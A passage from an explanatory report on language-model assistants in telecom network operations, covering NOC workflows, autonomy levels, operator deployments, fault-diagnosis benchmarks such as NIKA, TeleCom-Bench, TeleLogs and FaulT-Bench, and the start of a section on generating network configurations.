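# Risks of language model assistants in telecom network operations and standards work

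## How telecom networks are run and where language models are used

Telecom operators, the companies that run mobile and fixed networks, have begun to use large language models (LLMs) in this work. An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or commands in reply to a prompt. Engineers use LLMs to interpret alarms, draft settings for network equipment and look up the technical standards that the equipment follows. In a few networks, software built around an LLM can also change settings on live equipment. Telecom networks carry emergency calls as well as everyday traffic, so what an LLM is allowed to do, and who checks it, affects many people outside the industry.

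### The parts of a network

In a mobile network, the radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and antennas that connect phones to the operator's network. The core network's central systems identify subscribers, set up calls and data sessions, and route traffic. The transport network (fibre, microwave links and routers) joins the two. When someone dials an emergency number, the phone reaches a nearby base station by radio, the transport network carries the signal to the core, and the core sets up the call and passes it to the emergency service. A failed base station usually affects one neighbourhood, while a fault in the core can affect every subscriber.

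The British operator BT runs 20,000 large radio sites for about 30 million subscribers and monitors some 4,000 performance indicators per tower, according to ZenML's *Autonomous Network Operations Using Agentic AI* (2025), a summary of BT's work with Amazon's cloud business AWS. BT's 5G core is software, packaged in small units that run on computers around the country. Its monitoring systems constantly receive notices as these units start and stop.

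### The work of a network operations centre

The network operations centre (NOC) is the staff and systems that monitor an operator's network day and night and respond to faults. Equipment sends the NOC an alarm, a short coded message, when something stops working or crosses a limit. Many alarms can arrive at once, because one cut fibre can set off an alarm at every base station behind it. Staff group the alarms that seem related and open a ticket, a record of the incident that teams pass along until someone closes it. They then work back from the alarms and measurements to the fault that caused them, a step called root cause analysis.

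Diagnosing a fault can be slow. Red Hat, a software company that supplies operators, describes an engineer spending hours on a single infrastructure failure. The engineer has to find out whether the hardware or the software is at fault and which layer of the system the problem is in, then work out which commands would confirm the cause and how to fix it. BT's staff do this with what ZenML's summary calls a "museum of tools", built up over decades because every equipment supplier brought its own management system.

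Much of the rest of the work is planned changes to the configuration, the settings that determine how network equipment behaves. BT makes about 11,000 changes a week. In a typical procedure, an engineer writes the change, someone else approves it, and a team applies it in a quiet hour and watches the measurements. If the measurements get worse, the team performs a rollback, which returns the equipment to its last working configuration. Some operators can first try a change on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. Small changes go through the same procedure because they can also cause failures. BT's engineers have seen an edit to a single SRV record, an entry in the directory that network software uses to find other services, lead to failures elsewhere in the network.

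### 3GPP, Releases and specifications

Phones, base stations and core systems from different manufacturers work together because they follow the same specifications. 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, writes these specifications for 4G, 5G and 6G mobile networks. It publishes them in numbered, dated packages called Releases, and the same clause can differ from one Release to the next. To amend a specification, a 3GPP member submits a formal document called a Change Request.

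3GPP's *TS 28.100* (2022) is a typical example. "TS" stands for technical specification, the 28 series covers network management, and a version number beginning with 17 means the text belongs to Release 17. Engineers consult such documents to find out what a timer or message field means, whether a supplier's equipment behaves as it should, or whether a feature exists in the Release their network runs. They need the right Release as well as the right clause. TS 28.100 sets out how to measure a network's autonomy, which is discussed below.

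### What a language model adds

An LLM writes its reply piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, so it can take in material that older automation handles badly. Lee, Akyamac and colleagues argue in *Advancing AI*, a white paper from the equipment maker Nokia, that system logs, alerts and trouble tickets are all a kind of language, and that one model can process them together, whereas engineers now switch between separate tools. For example, an engineer might paste in two hundred lines of a router's log and ask which event came first.

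The same mechanism produces hallucinations, which are confident outputs that are false or unsupported by the source. In a NOC, a hallucination might be a command that looks like the supplier's other commands but does not exist on the equipment, or a citation of a 3GPP clause that deals with something else. Lee and colleagues list hallucination among the limits that suppliers still have to address, along with the lack of guaranteed deterministic behaviour (the same question can get different answers) and the cap on how much configuration or log data a model can process at once.

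One response is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Nokia's assistant combines RAG with a model that turns plain questions into database queries. In the white paper's worked example, a user asks what the most common alarm is and how to fix it. The assistant names the alarm, lists the command groups that deal with it, and cites two pages of a Nokia manual. The citations let an engineer check the wording, but they don't show whether the advice fits the problem. In this case it fits only loosely, because the user asked for a fix and the reply mostly explains how to change the alarm's urgency and reporting delays.

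Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data from one field. The South Korean operator SK Telecom has worked with the AI company Anthropic to fine-tune Anthropic's model Claude for telecom use, with customer service among the intended applications. According to ZenML, BT is interested in fine-tuning partly because general models handle the jargon and abbreviations of network operations poorly, and partly because a small fine-tuned model might do a narrow job faster and more cheaply than a large general one. Operators can fine-tune an open-weight model ("open model" for short), whose parameters they can download and run on their own machines. AT&T released a family of open models for telecom in March 2026, according to GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body. Operators can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a cloud partner.

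An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as reading alarms or changing settings, over several steps. STL Partners' *Agentic AI in telecoms* quotes a shorter definition from Howard Watson, BT's chief security and networks officer: "AI that does stuff." An agent working on a fault might fetch the list of active alarms, look up which sites connect through the same router, find the relevant page of the operating instructions and open a ticket. How much it can do to the network depends on the tools that the operator connects to it. With read-only tools it can only produce a diagnosis, but with a tool that writes configuration it can change how the network behaves.

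### The autonomy levels

Operators describe how automated their networks are on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. The scale's central idea is the closed loop, which is automation that detects, decides and acts without a person approving each action. The definitions below paraphrase TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

| Level | Name | What the system does |
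|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operations | Helps with monitoring; people carry out all the changing tasks by hand |
| 1 | Assisted operations | Runs a specific, repetitive subtask that staff set up beforehand |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs closed loops for particular units, under certain conditions, by fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain network domains, under policies that staff can reprogram |
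| 4 | High autonomy | Acts on predictions across several domains, using AI models that go on learning |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Runs closed loops across services and domains, including partners' networks, over the whole life of a service |

A "domain" here is a part of the network, such as the RAN or the core. TM Forum puts the big step between Level 3, where machines help people decide and still depend on human oversight, and Level 4, where the network makes the decisions and handles complex tasks by itself.

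3GPP's version of the scale, in TS 28.100, shows more exactly which tasks pass from people to the system. It divides network management into execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent handling. An intent is a plain-language statement of what the network should do, which a person or the system must then turn into configuration. For each level, a table assigns each group of tasks to people, the system or both, according to iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a web copy of the clause. At Level 3, the system takes over root cause analysis of faults, within limits that people have specified. For certain faults, it also predicts problems and evaluates ways to recover, according to iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*.

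An operator that announces Level 4 autonomy is rarely describing its whole network. TM Forum awards the level to a scenario, which combines one kind of work with one domain, such as fault management on the RAN. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that in TM Forum's scheme Level 4 applies to "select scenarios" and only Level 5 to all of them, a distinction press releases tend to omit. People also still do some of the goal-setting at Level 4. They state the objective, and the system works out how to meet it.

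Australia's NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, earned a Level 4 validation of this narrow kind in June 2026. The validation covers fixed wireless broadband during atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the service. According to Ericsson, an AI agent turns the operator's objective into tasks, monitors performance, isolates the cause of a problem, then generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. No person steps in during the "standard operational flow", a phrase that leaves open what happens outside it. Telecoms Tech News names no language model in the system, and an "AI agent" in telecom marketing need not contain one.

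Estimates of the industry's progress toward autonomous networks depend on what is counted. TM Forum began offering independent validation in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had made 40 awards to 17 operators, each for a single scenario. Surveys instead ask operators to grade themselves overall. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators reported Level 4 and 22% of executives expected to reach it within three years. A TM Forum survey cited by Telecoms Tech News found 21% at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum estimates that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

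### How much generative AI reaches the network

Operators mostly use language models outside network operations. GSMA stated on 2 March 2026 that only 16% of telecom deployments of generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or speech, including LLMs) had gone into network operations. The figure comes from the fourth-quarter 2025 edition of *Telco AI* (2026), which GSMA's research arm, GSMA Intelligence, released in January 2026, so it describes the market about a year ago. The same researchers found a similar pattern across all types of AI. TelecomLead's *Telecom Operators Accelerate AI Monetisation with New Revenue Models, Says GSMA Intelligence* reports that customer care accounted for nearly half of AI deployments in 2025 and network operations for just under a fifth.

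GSMA attributes the low share to general-purpose models doing badly on telecom tasks. It said this while launching a programme to build telecom-specific models, so it had an interest in that explanation. TelecomLead's account suggests a simpler reason. Operators started with low-risk automation, and a chatbot for billing questions carries less risk than a tool that touches base stations. Both explanations could be true. The percentage counts projects and doesn't show how much of a network any one project can alter.

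### Systems in live networks

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is the clearest case of an LLM-based agent acting on a live mobile network. The German operator built it with Google's Gemini models to prepare its radio network for crowds, and has run it in production since November 2025. Geelen, announcing the launch for Deutsche Telekom, described three stages. One agent searches public sources, including online directories and social media, for upcoming events in Germany, estimates their size and location, and verifies the information. A second agent checks whether nearby antennas can handle the load, monitors key metrics in real time, and recommends action if the load gets too high. A third carries out the recommendations, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configuration, and records its actions and their results.

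The system reads public web pages as well as the operator's monitoring, inventory, performance and coverage data, and it may change radio settings at the sites concerned. The agent decides when to make these changes. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, gives Deutsche Telekom's figures on how often it does so. In its first month the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. During the February 2026 Carnival season it identified about 130 events, each expected to draw over 10,000 people, and checked the 611 mobile sites that served them. Only five of those sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and the agent adjusted all five. Most of its work in that period was therefore finding events and checking sites.

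Deutsche Telekom also claims that the agent cut the time to manage a major event from hours to around a minute. At launch, the company claimed a reduction from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Neither claim comes with a description of how the company measured the time. It has started to extend the agent to its Czech and Croatian networks.

Ahmed Hafez, who leads network strategy and AI in networks at Deutsche Telekom, said in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* that a human team verifies and reviews what agents do, and that the operator is content to let the agents decide for most actions. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator is keeping human approval for critical changes as it extends agents from the RAN to the rest of its network.

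De Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production*, gives a much larger figure for this operator, reporting that its AI incident systems automatically resolved roughly 70% of network incidents in 2024, against a target of 90%. Neither RAN Guardian nor the OpenAI partnership can account for the 70%, because RAN Guardian launched after 2024 and the partnership was announced in December 2025. The figure probably reflects mostly older kinds of automation.

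BT's system with AWS turns network alarms into a probable cause and a list of affected customers. According to ZenML's summary, BT divides its network into "communities", groups of closely connected equipment within which a failure tends to spread, and assigns agents to each. When alarms arrive, the agents look up how the affected equipment is connected, then use RAG to search two stores of text, one containing operating instructions, supplier manuals and past incident reports, and the other containing earlier diagnoses that staff have confirmed. An LLM uses this information to suggest a cause. Agents for neighbouring communities also exchange findings, since a broken transport link may first appear as a problem in the RAN. A separate step estimates how many subscribers have lost each service.

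Conventional machine-learning models trained on BT's own measurements, not the LLM, detect the anomalies. The agents can create, update and close tickets. For each new use, they start by recommending corrective action, which staff review before anyone carries it out. BT plans to let more decisions through without review as its confidence grows. A system whose recommendations need staff review is closer to TM Forum's description of Level 3, although AWS and BT titled their December 2025 talk *Making Level 4 Autonomous Networks a reality with British Telecom*.

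It is less clear how much of this runs today. Celfocus, a contractor on the project, says the solution is already live in production. Amazon's *BT Group extends agreement with AWS* says BT is automating several processes in its NOC. BT's mobile networks lead, Reza Rahnama, was more cautious. In TelcoTitans' *BT seeks to bring self-healing network vision to life*, he said earlier attempts to use AI in the network had fallen short and described networks that act on intents as still to come. These accounts fit together if the diagnostic part is in use and the self-correcting part is mostly still to come. BT has also said its earlier efforts went wrong because it started AI projects before putting its data in order.

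### Trials and planned systems

Demonstrations outnumber systems like these. Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) reported in July that many operators have AI trials in network automation that look convincing in controlled conditions but cannot move into live production.

Deutsche Telekom and Google presented MINDR, the successor to RAN Guardian, ahead of the industry's Mobile World Congress in March 2026. Deutsche Telekom had tested and verified the system by then and planned the first production releases for later that year. Where RAN Guardian deals with radio sites, MINDR follows a service, such as voice calls, from end to end through the RAN, transport and core. Its agents collect signals from all three, test one another's hypotheses about the root cause, and report to a central coordinating program. Deutsche Telekom's fact sheet, *MINDR*,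 says the agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate" but doesn't specify which actions an agent may start on its own.

At the same congress, the Australian operator Telstra showed a proof of concept that handled an unplanned infrastructure failure in a live telecom cloud environment, the kind of data-centre platform on which core network software now runs. Red Hat, whose products Telstra used, describes two phases. In the first, an assistant gathered information from several suppliers' systems into one interface, and a human operator decided what to do. In the second, an agent drew on the suppliers' management platforms and Telstra's knowledge database, chose a remedy, and triggered a separate automation tool, Ansible, which moved critical network applications to healthy machines.

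Ansible records each action and applies written policies and access rules to it, so the agent chooses among actions that Telstra's staff have already authorised. Red Hat says recovery took minutes instead of hours. This is a supplier's account of one demonstration and doesn't give the number of attempts or failures.

Other projects are at a similar stage or an earlier one. TelcoTitans reports that BT, separately from its work with AWS, uses a telecom language model from the chip maker NVIDIA as a sandbox for research and development. T-Mobile USA, Telefónica and three smaller operators have supplied production network data to a TM Forum project on agents for the NOC, which is still a proof of concept. China Telecom may be further along, as TM Forum's 2024 blueprint includes a case study of the operator using its own LLM in network maintenance.

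STL Partners cites reports of more than 400 AI agents at AT&T and more than 2,000 at SK Telecom. These totals cover each company's whole business, counting agents that draft marketing copy alongside any that can retune a base station, so they give little indication of how agents are used in network operations.

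## Diagnosing network faults

Most assistants that diagnose network faults follow roughly the same steps as BT's. Software collects alarms, along with the equipment's counters, which keep running measurements of things like dropped calls and data speeds. It groups alarms that seem related and describes each group in text for a language model. The model then requests more data through its tools, checks that the reported event happened, names a root cause and proposes a remedy. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can lead to the engineer receiving a well-written account of the wrong fault.

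### Collecting and grouping the alarms

*Large language models for optical network O&M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff diagnose faults on optical networks, the fibre systems that carry traffic over long distances. To see which alarms belong together, staff need to know how the equipment connects as well as how it works.

A language model has only its general training and the text in its prompt, so it can misdiagnose a fault if the prompt leaves out the network's topology, the map of what connects to what. Suppose a cut fibre takes 40 base stations off the air, and the alarm list shows 40 unreachable sites and one loss of signal at a fibre terminal. An engineer who knows that all 40 sites connect through that terminal would check the fibre first. Without the topology, the same list also fits a regional power cut or a bad software update, and the model may choose either.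 This is why BT's agents look up the connections between affected equipment before they search past incidents. Keeping such a map complete takes work because optical networks, as Li and colleagues note, typically run for more than 20 years and accumulate equipment from several suppliers and generations.

Putting more data in the prompt creates a different problem. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces NIKA, a test that runs agents on emulated networks, where virtual devices run real routing software. It includes 640 incidents, covering 54 kinds of fault in five types of network. When the networks grew from about 11 devices to 27 and then to 101, the agents noticed that something was wrong about as often as before, but they found the faulty device and the cause less often. The two stronger models also processed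 nearly twice as much text. On a large production network, one incident can generate hundreds of alerts, most of them irrelevant to the cause.

### Choosing tools and gathering evidence

Once it has the description, the model works in a loop. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a ticket reports that one customer's traffic has slowed down. The model lists possible causes, calls a tool that turns on detailed measurement at a particular switch, reads the result and decides what to call next. NIKA offers more than 30 such tools, from simple connection tests to packet captures. Only 0.7% of the calls by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.6% of those by the smaller GPT-5-mini produced an error. Earlier studies had found models calling tools that did not exist, and Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to well-documented interfaces.

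Choosing the call that will expose the fault is harder. *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta et al., 2026) describes a NIKA incident in which a filter on one router silently discarded BGP messages, which routers use to tell one another about routes. All 70 test paths through the network worked perfectly because spare routers carried the traffic. In another incident, a name server was running and reachable, but a filter blocked the port on which it receives requests. An agent that stops after the usual connection tests would report both networks as healthy.

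SADE, an agent built by Tseng and colleagues, follows a fixed procedure adapted from the troubleshooting method of the equipment maker Cisco. It first tests whether devices can reach one another. If that reveals no fault, it inspects links, routing, individual machines and services, in that order. It then matches the symptoms to a family of faults and loads written instructions for that family, including the exact checks to run and when to stop. On 523 incidents, SADE scored 0.77 for identifying root causes on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named causes. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) without the procedure, scored 0.55. It also ran out of turns without submitting an answer in 15% of incidents, compared with 4% for SADE. A large part of diagnostic performance therefore depends on the instructions around the model, which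 operators can write and inspect themselves.

### Naming the cause

Wang and colleagues ran each model twice on a subset of 150 incidents and scored separately whether the agent noticed a fault, found the device responsible, and named the cause.

| Model | Noticed the fault | Located it | Named the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
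| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

GPT-5 did best on broken links, locating 97% of them, and worst on contention for resources, such as an overloaded server, where it located 58%. The researchers read its logs and found that in the harder cases the data contained persistent signs of trouble, such as corrupted packets and overflowing queues, but the agent gave only a diagnosis like "link unstable" or "transient congestion". These diagnoses restate the symptom and can mislead staff, since transient congestion suggests waiting, while corrupted packets suggest a cable or port that needs replacing.

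In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in models applied to telecom faults without extra structure: hallucination, unstable reasoning, and conclusions that fit the network evidence poorly. Their structured method improved accuracy and consistency on two sets of 5G faults.

Some of the failures in NIKA may come from errors in the test itself. Tseng and colleagues audited it and found that the software for planting faults sometimes failed to plant them, so an agent could lose marks for not finding a fault that wasn't there. With the original software, SADE got the lowest possible score in 17 of 39 runs. Once the researchers made sure that every fault was in place, it got the highest score in all 39. They had set these runs aside for developing SADE, so the error rate across the rest of NIKA is unknown,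 but the scores in the table are probably somewhat too low.

Wang and colleagues also cite a much higher figure for BiAn, a system that Alibaba Cloud uses on its own live network. BiAn found the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. Alibaba hasn't published the incidents, and finding the device is an easier task than explaining what went wrong with it.

### TeleCom-Bench

NIKA's networks resemble those of offices, data centres and internet providers. For mobile operators, the most detailed test of the whole sequence is *TeleCom-Bench*, from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 22,678 samples and ran eight models on them: Google's Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 and six Chinese models (Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-pro, Qwen3-32B and the larger Qwen3-235B). Each model answered every item three times with its reasoning mode on, and the majority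 answer counted.

Of the samples, 17,442 test knowledge of general theory, 3GPP protocols and ZTE's own products. The models scored between 52% and 71% on basic theory, but their scores on product knowledge varied much more. On questions about radio equipment, GLM-4.7 scored 23%, while Qwen3-32B scored 73%, slightly ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B. Xiao and colleagues think that exposure to suppliers' manuals in training matters more on these questions than model size.

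The remaining 5,236 samples cover six steps in optimising a network and repairing faults. ZTE ran agents on live commercial networks and turned their logs into test items. It kept optimisation runs only if they had measurably improved service without triggering performance alarms, and senior engineers reviewed the results. The reference answers are unusually well grounded because ZTE had tried the actions on real equipment.

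| Task | What the model must do | Samples | Lowest score | Highest score | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | Classify a request, e.g. as a fault or a capacity problem | 2,174 | 92.69 | 94.52 | 94.52 |
| Entity extraction | Pull out place names, cells and times | 365 | 81.25 | 99.72 | 99.72 |
| Event verification | Check from data whether the reported event occurred | 146 | 12.95 | 81.85 | 72.72 |
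| Tool invocation | Choose tools and give them the right parameters | 585 | 45.54 | 94.06 | 45.54 |
| Root cause diagnosis | Work back from alarms and measurements to the fault | 983 | 26.63 | 71.49 | 71.49 |
| Solution generation | Write the repair as a sequence of steps | 983 | 4.67 | 30.72 | 4.67 |

Extracting the details of an engineer's request is close to solved. In one example, an engineer asks for help with cells near a metro entrance that are overloaded in the early morning, and the model has to return the place and the time. Models are much less reliable at verifying that an event happened, although the evidence is only 146 samples of a single task, checking whether traffic on 4G cells is unbalanced. GLM-4.7 got 13% of these right. If a system skips or fails this check, it may go on to explain an event that may not have happened.

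Tool use also varies widely between models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to architecture, contrasting DeepSeek-V3.2, a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only part of its network at a time), with Qwen3-235B, which they call dense. But Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the comparison doesn't support their explanation.

The root cause score averages results from two different tasks. Qwen3-235B scored 99.5% on the first, which is drawn from ZTE's fault-handling agent. It scored 43.5% on the second, which involves analysing the alarms from one part of the network, and the best of the eight models reached only 62%. Alarm analysis is closer to what a NOC needs when it is busy, so the model's average of 71.49% overstates how useful it would be there.

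### The "Execution Wall"

Xiao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the last two rows of the table. They describe a universal "Execution Wall", in which models can diagnose a fault but cannot turn the diagnosis into a repair that equipment could execute. Their main example is Qwen3-235B, which falls from 71.49% on causes to 4.67% on remedies. They define the wall as a gap of more than 50 percentage points between these two scores, but only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 meet this definition. The gap is 49 points for Kimi K2, 27 for Gemini 2.5 and 17 for GLM-4.7. All eight models do badly on remedies, but some also do badly on causes.

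The scoring accounts for an unknown but probably large part of the drop. Xiao and colleagues graded these tasks by exact match, so a reply earned credit only if it reproduced the reference answer in content and format. In their worked example, an alarm reports that a 5G cell is out of service. The prompt lists 23 permitted tools, states the cause and recommends a cleanup command. The reference answer is to run the cleanup tool, check whether the alarm has cleared, and notify a person. Several of the models' replies run the right cleanup and then check the alarm. Some of these first check whether the alarm has already cleared, and some don't notify a person. That omission matters if the cleanup fails, but the replies would probably fix the fault described in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues present the example as evidence that models give unstructured advice and invent commands.

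Because the prompt supplies the cause and the recommended action, this task mostly tests whether a model can rewrite known advice in the form that ZTE's tools expect, not whether it can work out a repair. Gemini 2.5 scored 44% on the remedies in Chinese and 0.45% on those in English. A model that lacked the engineering knowledge would be unlikely to fail so completely in only one language, so formatting is the more likely cause of the low English score. The best-known figure, Qwen3-235B's average of 4.67%, is also in doubt because the detailed results give that model zero in both languages.

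The low scores still matter for automation. Software that runs a model's output directly may reject a step with a misnamed parameter, even if the idea behind it is sensible. An operator would also want every procedure to include the call to a person. The best result, Doubao-pro's 31%, is far below the 95% that Xiao and colleagues consider necessary for unattended use, though they don't derive that threshold. For an engineer who reads the suggestion before acting, exact agreement with one supplier's procedure is the wrong test. A better test would be to run each proposed repair on a digital twin and see whether the fault clears.

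The eight models also date from 2025, and none are from OpenAI or Anthropic. Results on a related task show how quickly such scores can change.

### TeleLogs

Engineers often investigate poor mobile coverage with a drive test, in which they drive a phone through an area and record its signal every second. In *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), most of them at the equipment maker Huawei, simulated such drives to create TeleLogs, a set of 5G faults with known causes. They used the settings of real base stations but generated the measurements. In every item, the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second, and the model must choose the most likely of eight explanations. These include an antenna that tilts too far down, a cell trying to cover more than a kilometre, interference between neighbouring cells, a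 car moving faster than 40 km/h, and a phone that stays too long on a weak cell.

In the published example, the phone's connection speed falls to 0.14 and then 13 megabits per second while it is connected to cell 919. The phone then switches to cell 737, and its connection speed soon passes 1,000. The solution works by elimination. The car is moving slowly and is within 100 metres of the antenna, which rules out the car's speed and distance as causes. The two cells share a base station, so the listed kind of interference is unlikely, and the phone has changed cells only once, so frequent switching is not the cause. The remaining explanation is that a neighbouring cell offered a much faster connection and the phone should have moved to it earlier.

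Guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows how scores have moved since.

| Model | Score on TeleLogs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 12% | Sana and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B, general reasoning model | 34% | Sana and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning on TeleLogs | 96% | Sana and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |
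| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Telecom-tuned model, 8.3 billion parameters | 96% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Classifier without written explanations | about 99% | Tavakkoli and colleagues, October 2026 |

The later figures come from *OTel* (Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the open telecom models that AT&T released in March. The general models' scores have margins of error of four to five points, so the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. The rise from 34% to about 80% is too big for chance to explain, and stronger general models have come out since these tests, so the 2025 scores on TeleCom-Bench are not a fixed limit.

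Specialised training still helps, even with small models. Sana and colleagues had larger models write out worked solutions, kept the correct ones, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate them, and then rewarded it for right answers. It reached 88%. To check for memorised patterns, they renumbered the causes and shuffled the tables. The small model dropped to 76%, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost less than three points. Powell's *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* reports that a version of Google's Gemma model that AT&T had fine-tuned came top on TeleLogs in an earlier round of tests for the mobile operators' leaderboard. It also reports that no model in that round scored 30 on TeleYAML, the test of writing configuration.

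The 99% classifier is a small model with an added output layer that picks one of the eight labels, so it gives no explanation. Its result suggests that operators may not need a language model to choose between possible causes when the list is short and there are plenty of labelled examples. TeleLogs meets these conditions by design, with simulated data, a complete list of causes and a single cause for each symptom. Real faults can overlap or have causes that nobody listed. Sana and colleagues leave multiple causes and real operational data to future work.

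### Diagnosing a healthy network

TeleLogs and NIKA also both assume that every case contains a fault, an assumption a NOC can't make. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It has 200 trouble tickets on eight emulated networks. In 80, the ticket correctly describes a real fault. In 48, there is a real fault, but the ticket blames the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the network is working properly and the ticket is mistaken. The researchers checked that the planted faults were present and that the healthy networks were working properly, then ran SADE, Claude Code, and a GPT-5-based agent three times each on every ticket.

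The agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 when the network had a real fault and the ticket was accurate. The score gives 70% of the weight to the diagnosis and 30% to the explanation. A misleading ticket hardly changed the average, because a real fault leaves traces that contradict the ticket. On the healthy networks, however, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it completed, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

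According to the logs, the agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, then kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless and presented it as the root cause. They mistook correlation for cause, since the oddity had been there all along and happened to be present when someone complained. SADE's library of fault instructions helps it find real faults, but also gives it more candidates to report on a healthy network.

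A convincing explanation offers little protection against false alarms. A separate language model graded how well the agents' observations supported their reasoning. On the healthy networks, SADE got the highest grade of the three, 0.93, but also raised the most false alarms. The evidence it cited did exist, so an engineer who checked only for that would not have caught the errors.

Tseng and colleagues rewrote the mistaken tickets in several styles, leaving the networks unchanged, and found that the wording made a large difference. Confident but wrong tickets caused few extra errors, because the agents could test a definite claim and reject it. When the tickets were vague, sounding unsure and giving no addresses or device names, the three agents reported non-existent faults in 47% of completed runs on average. Claude Code did so in 74%, and it ran out of turns in about half of all its runs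 on these tickets. The researchers wrote the tickets, so the mix in a real helpdesk will differ, but a customer who reports that "the internet keeps cutting out" is closer to the vague style than to the precise one.

### False alarms and trust

How much these errors matter depends on how rare serious faults are. Suppose a NOC's software produces 10,000 groups of alarms a day, 100 of them (1%) serious. An assistant flags 95% of the serious groups and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

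- Serious groups flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless groups flagged: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Share of warnings that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

So if an assistant is right 95% of the time on both kinds of group, about five out of six of its warnings are false. At ten minutes a warning, staff would spend more than 80 hours a day on the false ones. After a few weeks, an engineer has good reason to skim the warnings, and will sooner or later skim one of the 95 real ones. Staff also have little reason to examine the 9,410 groups the assistant passes over, because only five of them are serious.

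Catching more of the serious faults would barely raise the share of warnings that are real. Even if the assistant flagged all 100, only 17% of its warnings would be real. For half to be real, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless groups. The false alarm rates in FaulT-Bench are much higher. At 11%, about one warning in 12 would be real, and at 24%, about one in 26. Those rates come from agents responding to a person's complaint, so they may not apply to alarm groups, but no agent in the test came near 1%.

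Cost is another reason not to send every alarm group to an agent. Tseng and colleagues estimated that an investigation on a medium-sized network costs $1.44 with SADE and $0.20 with the GPT-5 agent. At those prices, 10,000 investigations a day would cost between $2,000 and $14,400. BT avoids much of this expense by using conventional models to detect anomalies and language models to investigate them. This also raises the share of serious cases among those the agents see, which makes their warnings more believable.

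None of these tests includes an engineer, so they measure how often a model is wrong, but not how often staff accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one after a run of false alarms. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published up to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for assistants that only read data and diagnose, but much less for systems that come closer to changing the network. The survey treats research on how people work with automation as evidence borrowed from other fields. Operators could collect their own evidence by comparing the cause the assistant suggested with the one staff recorded when they closed the ticket.

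## Writing network configurations

Engineers usually fix a fault by changing the configuration of equipment. They also write new configurations to launch a service or connect a customer. With a language model, an engineer can describe the intended result in plain words and have the model write the settings. The resulting file can load without an error and still damage the network.

### From a request to a loaded configuration

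A network slice is a logically separate network that runs on an operator's shared equipment with its own capacity and rules. If a regional ambulance service wants to send video from its vehicles, an engineer might type, "Create a slice for the ambulance service, 20 megabits per second per device, and keep the traffic off the public internet."

The model first breaks the request into an operation (create, rather than change or delete), a customer, a speed and a restriction. The software then retrieves the details the engineer left out, such as which slices already exist, which address ranges are free, and what a slice file looks like on this operator's equipment. The model writes the configuration, either as commands for a particular router or in a text format such as YAML, which pairs names with values. A program checks the configuration against a schema, a formal list of the permitted settings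 and the kind of value each one takes. If the file passes, the software loads it.

A much simplified result might look like this:

```yaml
slice:
  type: 1
  id: "0000A1"
  data_network: ambulance-private
  address_pool: 10.46.0.0/16
  max_downlink: 20 Mbps
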